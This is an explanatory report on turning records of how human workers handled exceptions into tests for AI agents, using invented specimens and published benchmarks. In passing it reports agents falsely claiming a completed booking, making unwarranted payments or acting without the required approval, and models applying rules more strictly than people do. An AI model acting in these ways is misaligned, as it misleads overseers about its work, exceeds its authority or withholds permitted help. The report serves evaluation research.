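# Building agent evaluations from records of how human workers handled exceptions

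## What is an exception, and why test agents on ones that people have handled?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by using tools, such as a customer database, a payment system or a server's command line. Companies use agents to answer customers, repair software and process orders, and much of that work follows a written procedure. An exception is a case that the normal procedure does not cover or would handle badly. People deal with exceptions at work every day and leave records of them in incident logs, maintenance records, dispatchers' notes and escalated complaints. Evaluators can turn these exception records into tests by putting an agent in the situation that a worker once faced and comparing the agent's actions with the worker's, or with how things turned out.

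Suppose a shop refunds unopened goods within 30 days of delivery. On day 36 a customer asks for her money back. The courier delivered the parcel on time, but a neighbour took it in and then went on holiday, so the customer has had it for only a week. The policy counts from delivery and has no clause about neighbours, so a clerk who followed it to the letter would refuse. Instead, the clerk handling her request asks a supervisor, grants the refund and types an exception record into the ticket, in this case two lines of explanation.

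A test case built from records of handled exceptions has a starting situation (the customer's message, the order history, the policy), a task, a set of tools and a rule for grading. The environment is whatever responds to the agent's actions during the test: the order database, the payment system and the customer, real or simulated. A grader is the program, model or person that applies the grading rule. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, outlines a set of graders for a refund. One checks the database to see whether the ticket is closed and the refund processed. Another checks that the agent verified the customer's identity and refunded no more than $100. A second language model judges whether the agent showed empathy and explained the result clearly. The guide distinguishes what an agent says from the outcome, because an agent can say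 it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation.

None of these checks is enough for the neighbour's parcel. "Refund processed" is a pass only if the refund was the right decision. The grader therefore also needs a reference answer, which is the cause, action or outcome it compares the agent's work with, and the policy does not supply one.

Engineers describe such situations as "off-nominal." NASA's *Concept of Operations Annotated Outline*, a template for describing how a planned system will work, calls for scenarios under nominal conditions, where nothing is wrong, and under off-nominal ones, where something has happened that requires the system to behave differently from normal. NASA's examples are failures, low performance, unexpected environmental conditions and operator errors. An off-nominal test puts an agent in such conditions.

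### Three things called exceptions

"Exception" can mean a system fault, such as a seized pump or a server that has run out of memory, where someone has to find the cause and restore service. It can also mean a case that the rules do not fit, like the late refund, where every machine works and the difficulty is deciding what to do. Programmers use the word in a third sense, which *Exception Handling Mechanisms* (Cameron, 2002) describes as an anomalous condition that stops a computation from continuing normally. A program "raises" or "throws" an exception, and another piece of code, the handler, catches it. An agent meets this kind of exception when a tool call returns a timeout or an error code.

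Software for running business processes has to distinguish between these. Camunda's *Error Handling* advises designers to ask whether an error has a business meaning and leads to a different course of work ("item not on stock") or is a technical malfunction ("network currently down"). A single event can involve several of these. If the shop's payment service breaks down, that is a system fault, and the agent's refund call then returns a tool error. A customer who needs the money before the service is back may present a case that no rule fits.

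This report covers system faults and cases that the rules do not fit, because people had to work out how to handle them. A tool error often has a standard technical response, such as trying again, and matters mainly as a symptom of a larger problem.

### Why written procedures leave exceptions

*Office Procedure as Practical Action* (Suchman, 1983) gives a reason to doubt that a company can eliminate exceptions by writing its procedures carefully. Suchman, then at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, taped and transcribed conversations in the accounting office of a large corporation in 1979. The written procedure for paying a supplier had seven steps. A clerk was supposed to match the purchase order, the receiving department's list of delivered goods and the supplier's invoice, check prices, quantities and tax, and file the papers behind a copy of the cheque.

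A past-due invoice arrived for items 6 and 7 of an eight-item order. The purchase order was missing. The receiving list showed that all eight items had been delivered, but the paid invoices on file covered only items 3 and 8, so items 1, 2, 4 and 5 looked unpaid as well. Yet the supplier had told the clerk that the past-due invoice was the last one. The clerk and her supervisor went through the files until the clerk noticed that the invoice for item 8 was a second page. Its tax did not match item 8 alone, so the missing first page must have listed the other four items, which the office had already paid for. The supervisor told the clerk to promise the supplier payment and ask for a copy of page one.

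None of the seven steps covers this search. Suchman concluded from it that, in general, procedures specify the intended outcome of the work, and workers must figure out how to reach it in each case. She called trying to make procedures complete "an endless task" and treated their incompleteness as "an irremediable fact". Her evidence is a single episode, which she offered as suggestive rather than exhaustive.

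*Exceptions and Exception Handling in Computerized Information Processes* (Strong and Miller, 1995) reports how often exceptions occurred in order processing at an unnamed Fortune 100 maker of electronic systems. Strong and Miller interviewed staff, watched the work for eight working days, and used company reports on about 1,000 orders. The firm processed about 100,000 orders a year. Software assigned each order to factories and to a shipping month, and 100 employees checked and corrected the results. Strong and Miller defined an exception as a case that computer systems cannot process correctly without manual intervention, which is broader than an error, and by that definition every order contained one. About 8% of orders, or 8,000 a year, left the office with an uncaught exception, which surfaced in the factory or at the customer's site.

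The 100% figure includes choosing a production week within the month that the software had assigned, which was an exception for the computer but routine for the employees. The figure therefore reflects the limits of the software more than those of the firm's procedures. The causes that Strong and Miller found are more useful. Some exceptions came from simple mistakes and some from poor design. Others arose from changes in the firm, which had added and merged factories while the program that assigned orders to them still followed the old rules.

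The most stubborn exceptions came from conflicting goals. Salespeople with revenue targets submitted incomplete orders to get them into production early. Official policy was first come, first served, but order processors knew from experience an unwritten list of priority customers. Management had built the official policies into the software, and Strong and Miller found that this produced more exceptions and made them harder to handle. Better-written rules would not have resolved the disagreement between sales and manufacturing.

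Workflow designers, who build software that passes tasks from one worker to the next, also leave some exceptions out on purpose, because a model that included every foreseeable deviation would be too complex to use. Handling the exceptions left out of the model is a field of its own. *Workflow Exception Patterns*, by Russell, van der Aalst and ter Hofstede, classifies the ways of handling exceptions to compare the support that different workflow products offer.

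### Three sources of off-nominal tests

An evaluator can test how an agent handles exceptions by inventing them, causing them, or looking up ones that have already happened.

Benchmark designers most commonly start by inventing test cases, and they can do this quite systematically. *Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes JourneyBench, a benchmark for customer-support agents. It represents a procedure as a graph in which each node is a task, such as a credit check, and each edge is a permitted next step. A language model drafted graphs for ten kinds of business. Five contact-centre workers reviewed each graph for logic, coherence and complexity, and a graph passed only if all five approved it on all three. Four passed, and the benchmark uses three of them, for telecommunications, online shopping and loan applications. A program then lists every path through each graph.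 Each path gives a normal test case, a second in which the customer withholds a required detail, and a third in which a tool fails. After duplicates are removed, 703 conversations remain, with a language model playing the customer.

Grading is strict. If the agent's tool calls differ in any way from the expected sequence, the conversation scores 0. Otherwise the score is

(number of correct parameter values supplied) ÷ (number of parameter values expected),

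and the benchmark reports the average over all conversations. GPT-4o, a 2024 model that later ones have long since superseded, scored 0.871 on normal cases when it had the whole procedure in one prompt. It scored 0.511 when a tool failed and 0.309 when a detail was missing. When a controlling program fed it one task at a time, the three scores were 0.873, 0.857 and 0.530.

Agents do perform worse on JourneyBench when a tool fails or a detail is missing. In these cases, though, the expected sequence only drops the calls that can no longer run, so an agent passes by stopping in the right place. Every case follows a path already in the benchmark's graph, so JourneyBench could never include a case like the neighbour's parcel.

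*Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the clutter of a real office. One agent reads an invented company's documents and chat messages, including outdated drafts, and builds a second agent to handle support tickets. On most of the 668 tickets, a simulated customer follows one of 14 scripted behaviours, such as giving a wrong booking number and correcting it a turn later, demanding a manager, typing in fragments, changing the subject, or asking the agent to skip a required step (labelled an "exception request"). The behaviour changes how and when the customer reveals facts, but not the correct result.

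Agents gave plain, cooperative customers a correct result 66% of the time, but did so less than half as often for customers who corrected themselves. Each ticket was tested with only one customer behaviour, so some of the gap may come from differences between the tickets. When an ineligible customer politely asked for a rule to be waived, roughly nine in ten agents made a payment that was not due, even when they had the rule. In other experiments, models have erred in the opposite direction and applied rules more strictly than people do. Devanathan and colleagues also deleted decisive clauses from two policies, which is about as close as a designer can get to a gap in the rules. Pass rates fell by a median of 15 percentage points. When the deleted clause covered who handled a certain kind of request, agents from six of the seven builders failed every such ticket because they sent the requests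 to a team now named only in a retired note. All the support agents ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which is older than several of the models that built them.

Here too the designers decide what the right answer is. The agent should leave the field alone or hand the case to a person when the policy has a gap, and it should refuse any request for an exception, because the invented airline has no supervisor who sometimes approves one. At Strong and Miller's firm, a test written from the official policy would have failed the order processors for favouring important customers, though they understood this to be in the firm's interest. Designers can also miss a good answer. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking test by finding a loophole in the policy that served the customer better than the expected solution.

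Fault injection is an old engineering technique in which testers deliberately corrupt data or cut off resources in a running system and watch what happens. *SRE-Marathon* (2026), for example, puts an agent in charge of a live application and injects faults on a schedule. The tester knows the true cause of each fault, and the system reacts as a real one would. But the method requires something testers can break, which rules out most refund disputes, and somebody still has to choose the faults. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) bases its mix of injected tool errors on incidents in 1,774 public software repositories.

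Exception records take that idea further by supplying the whole situation, not just how often things break. They are useful because, according to NASA's handbook for software engineers, engineers cannot feasibly list all the causes of off-nominal behaviour in advance. The handbook therefore tells them to add evidence from testing and log files to their requirements analysis.

### The case for records, and the doubts

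A record shows that a case was hard for somebody. In Suchman's office, a missing first page set a clerk and her supervisor searching through old payments, a problem that a designer would probably not have thought of. The clutter in a record is also real. The decisive clue in that case was a page number on an invoice the clerk had already pulled from the files, and she noticed it while her supervisor was still searching a folder of past payments. Invented cases tend to be cleaner, including the behavior of the people in them. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared simulated customers with human ones and found that 1% of the messages from GPT-4o were short, against 29% of those from people. The simulated customers were also more uniformly polite and gave more specific information, which created an "easy mode" for the agents under test.

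The record also often shows what a competent person did with the same problem, and sometimes whether it worked. This gives the grader a response to compare with the agent's when the policy doesn't cover the case. Getting started also takes little work. Anthropic advises teams to start with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, and to look for them in the bug tracker and the support queue.

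According to the same guide, two experts should independently reach the same verdict on a good test case. Experts are most likely to differ on exceptions. Another supervisor might have refused the late refund, and the one who granted it may have been wrong.

Some exceptions also never reach the record. The accountants Suchman studied completed their files afterward so that the papers would show an orderly payment. Someone searching those files for exceptions might well have missed this one. If records are public, an agent may have seen the case and its solution in training, or may look them up during the test. Private records contain customers' complaints and workers' mistakes, and none of those people agreed to have them used in tests.

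Finally, records describe past conditions, so a test set built from them can become outdated. At the firm that Strong and Miller studied, order processors were still making special checks on orders from one sales region after its management had changed and the problems had stopped.

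## What do work records say about exceptions, and what do they leave out?

Workers write records to hand a problem to the next shift, document a repair, direct an ambulance or show an auditor why money left an account. They rarely write them so that a stranger can work through the decision again later. As a result, each kind of record is good for some parts of a test case and poor for others.

| Record | Who writes it, and when | Purpose | Usual fields | What it best supplies to a test case |
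|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident log | Engineers or operators on duty, during the incident | Coordinating the response | Times, alerts, actions, names | Starting situation and order of events |
| Post-incident review | An engineer or investigator, days or weeks later | Explaining the cause and preventing a repeat | Summary, timeline, cause, impact, follow-up | Reference answer |
| Maintenance work order | A planner or operator opens it; a technician completes it after the repair | Scheduling, costs, equipment history | Order number, dates, equipment, codes for part and activity, short notes | Symptom and repair |
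| Dispatcher notes and call log | Call-taker or dispatcher, during the call; software adds times | Sending the right units; later review | Caller, address, problem, units sent, times | The caller's account and a timed sequence of actions |
| Escalated customer-service case | A front-line clerk, then a supervisor or specialist | Getting a decision and justifying it | Messages, order history, reason for escalation, resolution | Task, customer's words and final decision |

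The specimens below are invented.

### Incident logs and post-incident reviews

Suppose that card payments start to fail at the shop that refunded the neighbour's parcel. The engineer on duty might leave this log:

> 14:02 Alert, 38% of card payments failing. 14:09 Priya looking, checkout servers healthy. 14:21 Rolled back today's release, no change. 14:34 Payment provider's certificate expired? Phoning them. 14:52 Provider confirms. Switched to backup provider, failures dropping. 15:10 Closed.

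The log records that Priya first wrongly suspected that day's software release, rolled it back and saw no improvement. An evaluator could start an agent at 14:09 with the same alert and compare its steps with hers. But the log gives "checkout servers healthy" as a conclusion, without the graphs she based it on. The evaluator has to find those graphs in the monitoring system, if the company still has them, or make them up.

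A colleague might write the review a week later:

> Cause: payment provider's security certificate expired. Impact: about 50 minutes of failed payments. Follow-up: add an alert for certificates close to expiry.

This account gives the grader a clear reference answer but omits the withdrawn release, so the fault looks easier to find than it was. A test designer who took the starting situation from the review could easily tell the agent something Priya did not know at 14:09. Engineers' chat messages from the incident often fill in some of what the review omits, so some benchmark designers use them.

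The safety researcher Hollnagel (2017) writes in *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?* that incident investigators need to work out how people should have done the job, and that this often turns into inventing stories about the past, such as "if only they had done X". He also regrets that organisations often have to explain how people worked when something has gone wrong, but almost never when the work has gone well. Test cases drawn from incident reviews will therefore contain plenty of failures and few exceptions that somebody handled smoothly.

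### Maintenance work orders

> Work order 48213. Opened 3 March, closed 5 March. Equipment: cooling pump P-107. Type: corrective. Problem: vibration. Cause: [blank]. Action: replace. Part: bearing. Labour: 6.5 h. Notes: "Noisy again. Changed brg, ran ok."

This record has nearly enough detail for a test question (the pump vibrates, so what should the technician do?) but is a poor basis for the answer. The technician changed the bearing, but that does not show that the bearing was at fault. "Again" suggests that an earlier repair did not last, and "ran ok" could mean ten minutes or a month. It is also unclear whether the technician checked the shaft's alignment. An evaluator can fill some of these gaps by looking for later work orders on the same pump. If the noise came back in April, the repair probably failed.

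Real orders also contain errors. *Cleaning Maintenance Logs with LLM Agents for Improved Predictive Maintenance* (Dimidov, Hawlader and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier studies of them. Truck maintenance logs had missing entries and typing mistakes. Logs for hospital sterilisers had uncertain dates, left out some repairs, and included preventive jobs that were not responses to a failure. In a study of after-sales service at Finnish multinational manufacturers, technicians frequently omitted the codes for component, reason and action, which a test designer would most like to use as a reference answer.

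Dimidov and colleagues also had a real fleet log from Grupo A, a Colombian industrial group, covering 2021 to 2024. They found six main kinds of noise in it. Some orders identified a vehicle by its tracking device instead of its licence plate, and others concerned vehicles outside the fleet. The log also contained misspelled or non-standard terms, empty fields, and entries made to test the computer system. Some end dates contradicted how the vehicle had been used.

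They then tested whether agents could clean such a log. Companies rarely release their maintenance data, so a program generated synthetic orders, 210 at a time, with 30 clean and 30 containing each kind of noise. An agent received one order and could query tables of vehicles, workshop operations and daily odometer readings. It then had to accept the order, reject it or correct a single field. Its instructions contained no worked examples.

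| Order | Correct response | GPT-5 | Five other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Accept | 99.3% | 92.7–98.7% |
| Vehicle outside the fleet | Reject | 98.7% | 94.7–100% |
| Test of the computer system | Reject | 99.7% | 56.0–98.7% |
| Missing value | Fill in | 100% | 0.7–99.3% |
| Invalid term | Correct | 83.7% | 21.3–86.0% |
| Wrong vehicle identifier | Correct | 27.7% | 0–9.3% |
| Wrong end date | Correct | 0% | 0% |

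None of the models, which date from 2025, corrected a wrong end date, though newer ones may do better. To find one, the agent had to notice from the odometer that the vehicle was back on the road before its repair had supposedly ended. This is a problem for anyone who wants agents to prepare test cases, because the designer relies on dates to decide which sensor readings the technician could have seen and which came after the repair.

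The synthetic fleet was also simpler than a real one, since all its vehicles were the same model and each went to the workshop at most once. More fundamentally, an agent cleaning the records may be able to turn "brg" into "bearing", but it cannot recover a check of the shaft that the technician never wrote down.

De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) built the 6,690 multiple-choice questions in *DiagnosticIQ* from rules that engineers had written, not from work orders. The 118 rules cover 16 types of equipment, such as boilers, chillers and air-handling units. Each rule combines sensor conditions, which must hold for a certain time, with the things a technician should then check or repair. If a rule applies when (A or B) and C are true, a program splits it into "A and C" and "B and C" and writes separate questions for each. For most questions, the right option is one of the rule's own actions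 and the wrong options come from other rules.

Claude Opus 4.6, since superseded by newer models, scored highest of the 29 language models tested. It answered 73.6% of questions correctly, averaged over the types of equipment, and 59.8% when the number of options rose from four to ten. Nine practitioners averaged 45.0% on a small sample. None of the practitioners found the right answer on 12 of the questions, but leading models answered 10 of those correctly.

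De Silva and colleagues take the practitioners' low scores as confirmation that the questions require specialist knowledge beyond operating experience. But the practitioners may have chosen what they would really check first, while the answer key followed the people who wrote the rules. The scores alone cannot show which explanation is right. Work orders have faults, but they would at least show what technicians did when the same alarm went off.

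An exception is often a familiar case with one detail changed, and a variant of DiagnosticIQ tests models on such cases. De Silva and colleagues reversed the comparisons in the rules' conditions, so that "above 80°F" became "below 80°F", and added the option "None of the above", which became the correct answer. Claude Opus 4.6 still picked the original answer 63.4% of the time, and none of the eight models tested chose "None of the above" in more than 24.0% of cases. The models seem to have recognised a familiar rule without checking whether its conditions held.

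The benchmark is also effectively smaller than its number of questions suggests. It has 5,180 questions that ask for the most relevant action, but questions from the same rule are so alike that these provide only about as much information as 130 independent questions, which is too few to distinguish the leading models.

### Dispatcher notes and call logs

> 21:47 Caller's mother fell on stairs, awake, hip pain. 21:48 Address confirmed, use side gate. 21:50 Ambulance 12 sent. 21:53 A12 stuck, level crossing shut. Sent A7 instead. 21:55 Told caller not to move her. 22:04 A7 on scene.

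The exception here is the closed crossing. The dispatcher typed the notes during the events, so they contain little hindsight, and the call recording has what the caller said. But the notes give no reason for choosing ambulance 7. To judge an agent's choice, an evaluator needs to know where every other ambulance was at 21:53. Those locations may be in the dispatch software, but they are not in the notes.

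Emergency call centres also review some of their calls, so an evaluator may have a second person's judgement of the work. For *LogiDebrief*, Chen, An and colleagues (2025) worked with the emergency communications department in Nashville, Tennessee, where quality staff reviewed 3.32% of calls (about 2,000 to 2,300 a month) and spent 11.5 minutes on each. At that speed, reviewing every call would take more than 11,000 hours a month. The review form always covers the address and the caller's name and telephone number. Other checks, such as whether the call-taker asked if the patient was breathing normally, depend on the call. The possible answers are "yes", "no", "refused" (by the caller) and "not applicable".

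LogiDebrief fills in this form automatically. Chen and colleagues worked with the quality staff to turn the call-taking manuals into 2,215 requirements, each with the conditions under which it applies. For example, the call-taker should tell the caller not to raise a limb bitten by a snake, but to raise one bitten by another animal. A language model searches the transcript for evidence of each condition and action, and a program combines the findings.

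They tested the system on 1,244 real calls that staff had already reviewed. Using GPT-4o, it scored 94.3 out of 100 for completing the entire form correctly. The same model scored 58.9 when it had extracts from the manuals and worked examples in its prompt but no formal logic. (The measure is the F1 score, which falls both when a system misses things and when it raises false alarms.)

Professional call-takers seldom make mistakes, so the real calls contained few errors. They also did not include rare emergencies such as aircraft crashes. Chen and colleagues therefore added 13,200 simulated calls in which a scripted call-taker had access to only 25%, 50% or 75% of the required actions. LogiDebrief did about as well on these as on the real calls. The simulated calls contain many known errors, but all of them are omissions, whereas a real call-taker can also ask the right question and misunderstand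 the reply.

These reviews pose another problem for testing exception handling because they measure whether the call-taker followed the protocol. If a caller is whispering from a cupboard while a burglar searches the house, the call-taker might sensibly skip a required question to keep her quiet. As Chen and colleagues describe the form, it has no answer for a justified departure, so the skipped question would be a "no", just as if the call-taker had forgotten to ask it.

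*DispatchMAS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) simulates both sides of an emergency call. A language model turns patient details from MIMIC-III, a database of hospital records, into a scene with a caller, a place and visible symptoms. One agent plays the caller. Another plays the dispatcher and retrieves instructions for whichever of 32 types of complaint seems to fit. Both agents have the same five transcripts of real 911 calls as examples of how people talk in an emergency.

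Four physicians rated 100 simulated calls and found that the dispatcher contacted the right additional services in 94% of them, gave advice in 91%, and told the caller to ring back if necessary in 97%. They mostly agreed on the 20 calls that all four rated, but differed significantly on whether the questions were relevant and whether the dispatcher had contacted the right services. No professional dispatchers took part, which Li and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Hospital records can make the patient's condition realistic, but they do not show what a bystander could see before the ambulance came, or what a dispatcher did when the ambulance got stuck. Five transcripts can make a simulated caller sound convincing, but they are far too few to represent the range of things that go wrong.

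In *DispatchRAG*, Adhipradhana, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) used 500 dashcam clips of traffic accidents and no dispatcher records. They labelled the clips by hand, using 19 passages from Japanese law and emergency guidelines to choose one of four levels of urgency and the services to send. In their system, one model describes the crash and another applies the rules. The system matched the urgency label in 47% of clips, compared with 23% to 35% for three models that did everything in one step. Of the 180 crashes labelled as needing no ambulance, Gemini 2.5 Flash sent one to 175 and DispatchRAG sent one to 58. But DispatchRAG also failed to send an ambulance to 62 of the 320 crashes labelled as needing one.

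The labels in that dataset record what the rules require, given what a camera captured. A working dispatcher also has the caller's account, knows which ambulances are free, and may hear back from the crew that a driver who looked unhurt was bleeding internally. DispatchRAG can therefore test whether a system applies a protocol, but it doesn't show how dispatchers cope when the protocol does not fit. None of the three studies covers railway, airline, freight or power-grid control rooms, where the difficulties may be quite different.

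### Escalated customer-service cases

The clerk who dealt with the neighbour's parcel might have left this ticket:

> Ticket 90417. Request: refund, day 36. Escalated because: outside policy. Notes: "Neighbour had parcel, cust only got it day 29. Asked Dana, ok to refund." Resolution: refunded in full, goodwill. Closed.

Tickets like this are easy to find because the clerk had to give a reason for passing the case up. They are also fairly easy to turn into tests. The customer's messages provide the task, the order database and payment system that the clerk used can become the agent's tools, and the record includes the decision.

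The record mostly leaves out the reason for the decision. The note "Asked Dana, ok to refund" does not show whether Dana checked the courier's records, whether the price mattered, or whether she would have agreed if it had been the customer's third request that year. The company may also use the code "goodwill" for apologies after a rude phone call, so a search for that code would return cases with little in common. Once the ticket closes, probably nobody checks whether the story about the neighbour was true.

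A designer who reuses this ticket has to decide what the clerk did right. She recognised that the policy did not fit and asked someone with the authority to set it aside. If the test environment contains no supervisor, an agent cannot make that request.

### What workers know and do not write down

Hollnagel uses "work as imagined" for people's assumptions about how work should be done and "work as done" for how it is done in practice. A written procedure belongs to the first category. Records fit better in another category, "work-as-disclosed", than in the second. Work-as-disclosed means the details that people are willing to share. Steve Shorrock suggested the category, and the consultancy Human Reliability mentions it in *Human factors safety critical task analysis (SCTA)*.

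Work records can leave out a lot even when nobody is hiding anything, as photocopier repair shows. The anthropologist Julian Orr was studying Xerox's service technicians by 1984 and described their work in *Talking about Machines* (1996). Xerox gave the technicians step-by-step guides for diagnosing and repairing machines. According to an account in Books In Progress, Orr found that they solved the most baffling problems by discussing them, and learned most from what he called "war stories", in which they told each other how they had worked through a difficult fault. They told these stories during diagnosis, when the facts did not add up, and also talked about machines over lunch. An evaluator with only the repair records might learn which part a technician had changed, but not about the conversation that led to the repair.

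Brown and Duguid (1991), in *Organizational Learning and Communities-of-Practice*, concluded more broadly from workplace studies of this kind that how people work usually differs fundamentally from how organisations describe it in manuals, training programmes and job descriptions. They also concluded that organisations tend to rely on those descriptions anyway.

Work records sometimes omit what the worker could see. *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (Hoffman, 2005) describes a weather forecaster who predicted when fog would lift by looking towards the city centre and counting the visible floors of a building. If she could not see the tenth floor by ten in the morning, pilots would not take off until after lunch. Hoffman says nobody would put this in a formal operating procedure. An archive could contain her forecast and all the official measurements but not the observation she relied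 on. An agent tested on that archive would have to match her answer with less evidence than she had. To avoid this, the evaluator needs a snapshot, a stored copy of what people could observe when the exception occurred, though even a good snapshot may not include what a worker saw through a window.

Records omit workarounds for a different reason. An article in the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory points out that people in healthcare often complete necessary tasks despite obstacles such as missing equipment, and do not necessarily report the obstacle. The record then shows an ordinary completed task. Hoffman adds that many of the strategies experts keep out of documents depart from what the experts are supposed to do, which gives them a reason not to write those strategies down.

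Of the details missing from work records, the options a worker rejected matter most for grading. Suppose an agent recommends realigning the shaft of pump P-107, which the technician did not do. If the technician considered realignment but decided against it because the plant could not spare the pump for a whole day, the agent has missed a constraint. If the technician never thought of it, the agent may have had the better idea. The work order is the same in both cases, so a grader cannot use it to tell them apart.

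An unrecorded approval can also lead a grader to pass an agent that should fail. An agent that refunds the late parcel without asking anyone leaves the order database in the same state as the clerk did. A grader that checks only the database would pass it, although the clerk needed approval for the refund. If the records also omit what happened afterwards, the grader can compare the agent's solution with the worker's but can't assess whether the worker's solution was good.

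Other records can close some of these gaps. Phone logs may confirm that the clerk called her supervisor, and sensor data may show that the pump ran quietly for a year. But the only way to learn which options someone rejected, or which cues made them suspicious, is usually to ask them.

### Interviews that recover the reasoning

Psychologists developed an interview called the critical decision method for this purpose. *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* (Klein and MacGregor, 1988) describes how Klein, MacGregor and their colleagues used it with fire commanders, paramedics, tank platoon leaders and others. *Critical decision method for eliciting knowledge* (Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor, 1989) explains that the method builds on the older critical incident technique by adding questions about the basis of expertise, such as how a person told two similar situations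 apart.

The interviewer first chooses an incident in which experience made a difference, preferably one that a less experienced person might have handled badly. The worker tells the whole story with as few interruptions as possible. Together they then make a timeline, and often a map, which helps the worker remember details and exposes contradictions. Finally, the interviewer goes back over the timeline and asks about each decision point and each change in the worker's understanding.

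Klein and MacGregor define a decision point as a moment when the person could have chosen a different course of action. In a test built from a record, the term refers more narrowly to the moment when the agent takes over from the worker. The interview yields a list of moments when this handover could happen.

Several of its questions cover what the records leave out. The interviewer asks which options the worker considered and rejected, and why, what the worker saw or heard, what information was lacking, and where a novice would probably have gone wrong. Firefighters, for instance, described choosing between a harness, a strap and a ladder belt to make a rescue, and judging the heat of a fire by the colour of its smoke. One commander ordered a crowd to move back because he remembered an earlier fire in which a billboard had crashed into the street after its supports burned away. A log of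 that incident might contain only the order. An evaluator who also knows about the billboard can tell what an agent would have to notice to give the same order for the same reason.

Klein and MacGregor call eliciting knowledge from experts costly and time-consuming, and note that the best experts may be too busy to take part. The interview is also fairly difficult to conduct. Global Cognition, a website about the psychology of thinking, advises that it takes study and practice, and that two interviewers commonly work together. *Structured Analysis of Critical Decision Method Data*, by Harenčárová, sets out a five-step version of the analysis for emergency medicine, which starts with a chart of the decisions and ends with a comparison across incidents. Interviewing everyone is not feasible for a benchmark with thousands of cases, but a team with 30 carefully chosen cases might manage it.

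Hoffman offers a shorter version, the "Recent Case Walkthrough". The worker describes the latest problem step by step, corrects the interviewer's timeline, and explains what information they used for each judgement and where they got it. The method is mainly meant to introduce an analyst to an unfamiliar field, so it is likely to miss some of what the full interview would find. It may still be enough to reveal that the technician was working under a deadline.

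Interviews also have to take place fairly soon after the event. Klein and MacGregor looked for incidents from the previous three months, although they found that people still remembered critical ones clearly after a year or more. Those incidents were vivid, sometimes with lives at stake, and people had thought about and discussed them many times since. A clerk is unlikely to remember a late refund nearly as well, so the reasoning behind most tickets in a ten-year archive is lost.

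Workers' recollections of what they thought can be incomplete or wrong. In *Critical Incident Technique*, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality warns that the parent method's reliability is questionable, and that workers may be reluctant to take part when their own performance is under scrutiny. Klein and MacGregor had particular trouble getting experts to identify cues, because experts often recognise a situation so quickly that they are hardly aware of which cues they used. An evaluator should therefore keep the interview separate from the original record and check one against the other where possible. The monitoring system may confirm that Priya saw a certificate warning at 14:30, but her memory is probably the only evidence that she considered restarting the servers and decided not to.

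## How does a record become a test case?

A designer turns an exception record into a test case in seven steps: choose the record, order its events in time, fix the decision point, remove what people learned later, state the task as the worker received it, write the reference answer, and have a second person check the result. In the following invented example, a refrigerated lorry breaks down at night, and the dispatcher writes this note at the end of the shift:

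> 06:40. Lorry 31 (chilled meals) broke down 02:10, alternator, no roadside repair. 6 h safe temp left. Norvik 3 h away. Used Halden, not approved, 40 min. Delivered 06:15, temp fine.

Company policy is to use approved carriers, which include Norvik but not Halden. The dispatcher phoned Omar, the duty manager, and got his approval before booking Halden, but left the call out of the note.

### From the note to a timeline

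The designer chooses this record because following the policy meant a long wait while the load warmed, and the dispatcher had to decide what to do. The company also still has that night's phone log, workshop report and delivery receipt. A note such as "lorry 12 late, sorted" may come from a more interesting night, but it has too little detail to build a case from.

The designer then puts the events in order, with a source for each.

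| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 02:10 | Driver phones: engine and cooling have stopped. Load is safe for about six hours | Call recording, load sheet |
| 02:15 | Norvik offers a lorry in three hours | Note, phone log |
| 02:21 | Halden offers a lorry in 40 minutes | Note, phone log |
| 02:24 | Dispatcher phones Omar, who approves Halden | Phone log (the call), both men's memories (its content) |
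| 02:28 | Dispatcher books Halden | Booking email |
| 04:05 | Mechanic finds a failed alternator and cannot repair it at the roadside | Workshop report |
| 06:15 | Customer accepts the load, temperature within limits | Delivery receipt |

The timeline corrects the note in two places. The note mentions the alternator together with the breakdown, as if the dispatcher had known about it at 02:10, but the mechanic found the fault nearly two hours later. The phone log also shows the call to Omar, so the designer asks both men about it.

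### Where the agent takes over

The decision point determines what the case tests. If the agent takes over at 02:28, Omar has given his approval and only the booking remains. At 02:24, the agent has both offers and must realise that it needs permission. At 02:10, it must also work out that the load may have to move, and find someone to move it. The designer picks 02:10, which makes the hardest test but takes the most work to build, because the environment must simulate replies from whichever carrier the agent phones.

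Software makes this step easier, because developers store every version of their code with a date. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) describes a benchmark of past incidents in the software of self-driving heavy vehicles. In each case, the agent gets the code from just before the fix and a limited part of the earlier development history. It cannot see the fix, the diagnosis or anything else that came later.

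### What the dispatcher did not know yet

Hindsight leakage is information in a test case that became known only after the decision point. Some of it is easy to spot, such as the delivery time and the final temperature, which the designer deletes because they would show the agent that using Halden had worked.

The alternator is easier to miss because it seems to be part of the breakdown. But at 02:10 nobody knew whether a mechanic could restart the lorry, and an agent that knows this no longer has to consider waiting for a mechanic. The six-hour figure can stay because the dispatcher worked it out from the load sheet during the driver's call.

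Halden's name is harder to deal with because the carrier directory listed it at 02:10, so knowing about it didn't require hindsight, but the directory also listed 30 other firms. If the case named only Norvik and Halden, the agent wouldn't have to search the directory. The designer therefore removes both names from the text and gives the agent the whole directory.

The wording of the task can also reveal the answer. "Find a replacement carrier" implies that the load should move, and "Decide whether to use an unapproved carrier" nearly gives the answer away. The dispatcher had a driver on the phone asking what to do, so the agent gets the same question.

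### The answer and the second reader

A designer working only from the note would probably write "book Halden" as the reference answer. An agent that booked Halden without asking anyone would then pass, like the agent that refunded the late parcel without approval. The test would also fail an agent that waited for Norvik, even though Norvik's lorry would have arrived nearly three hours before the food became unsafe.

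The designer writes down what any acceptable solution must achieve. The load must be in a working refrigerated lorry by 08:10, and the duty manager must approve any unapproved carrier before the agent books it. An agent can pass with either Halden or Norvik, so the designer doesn't have to decide whether the dispatcher was right to prefer Halden.

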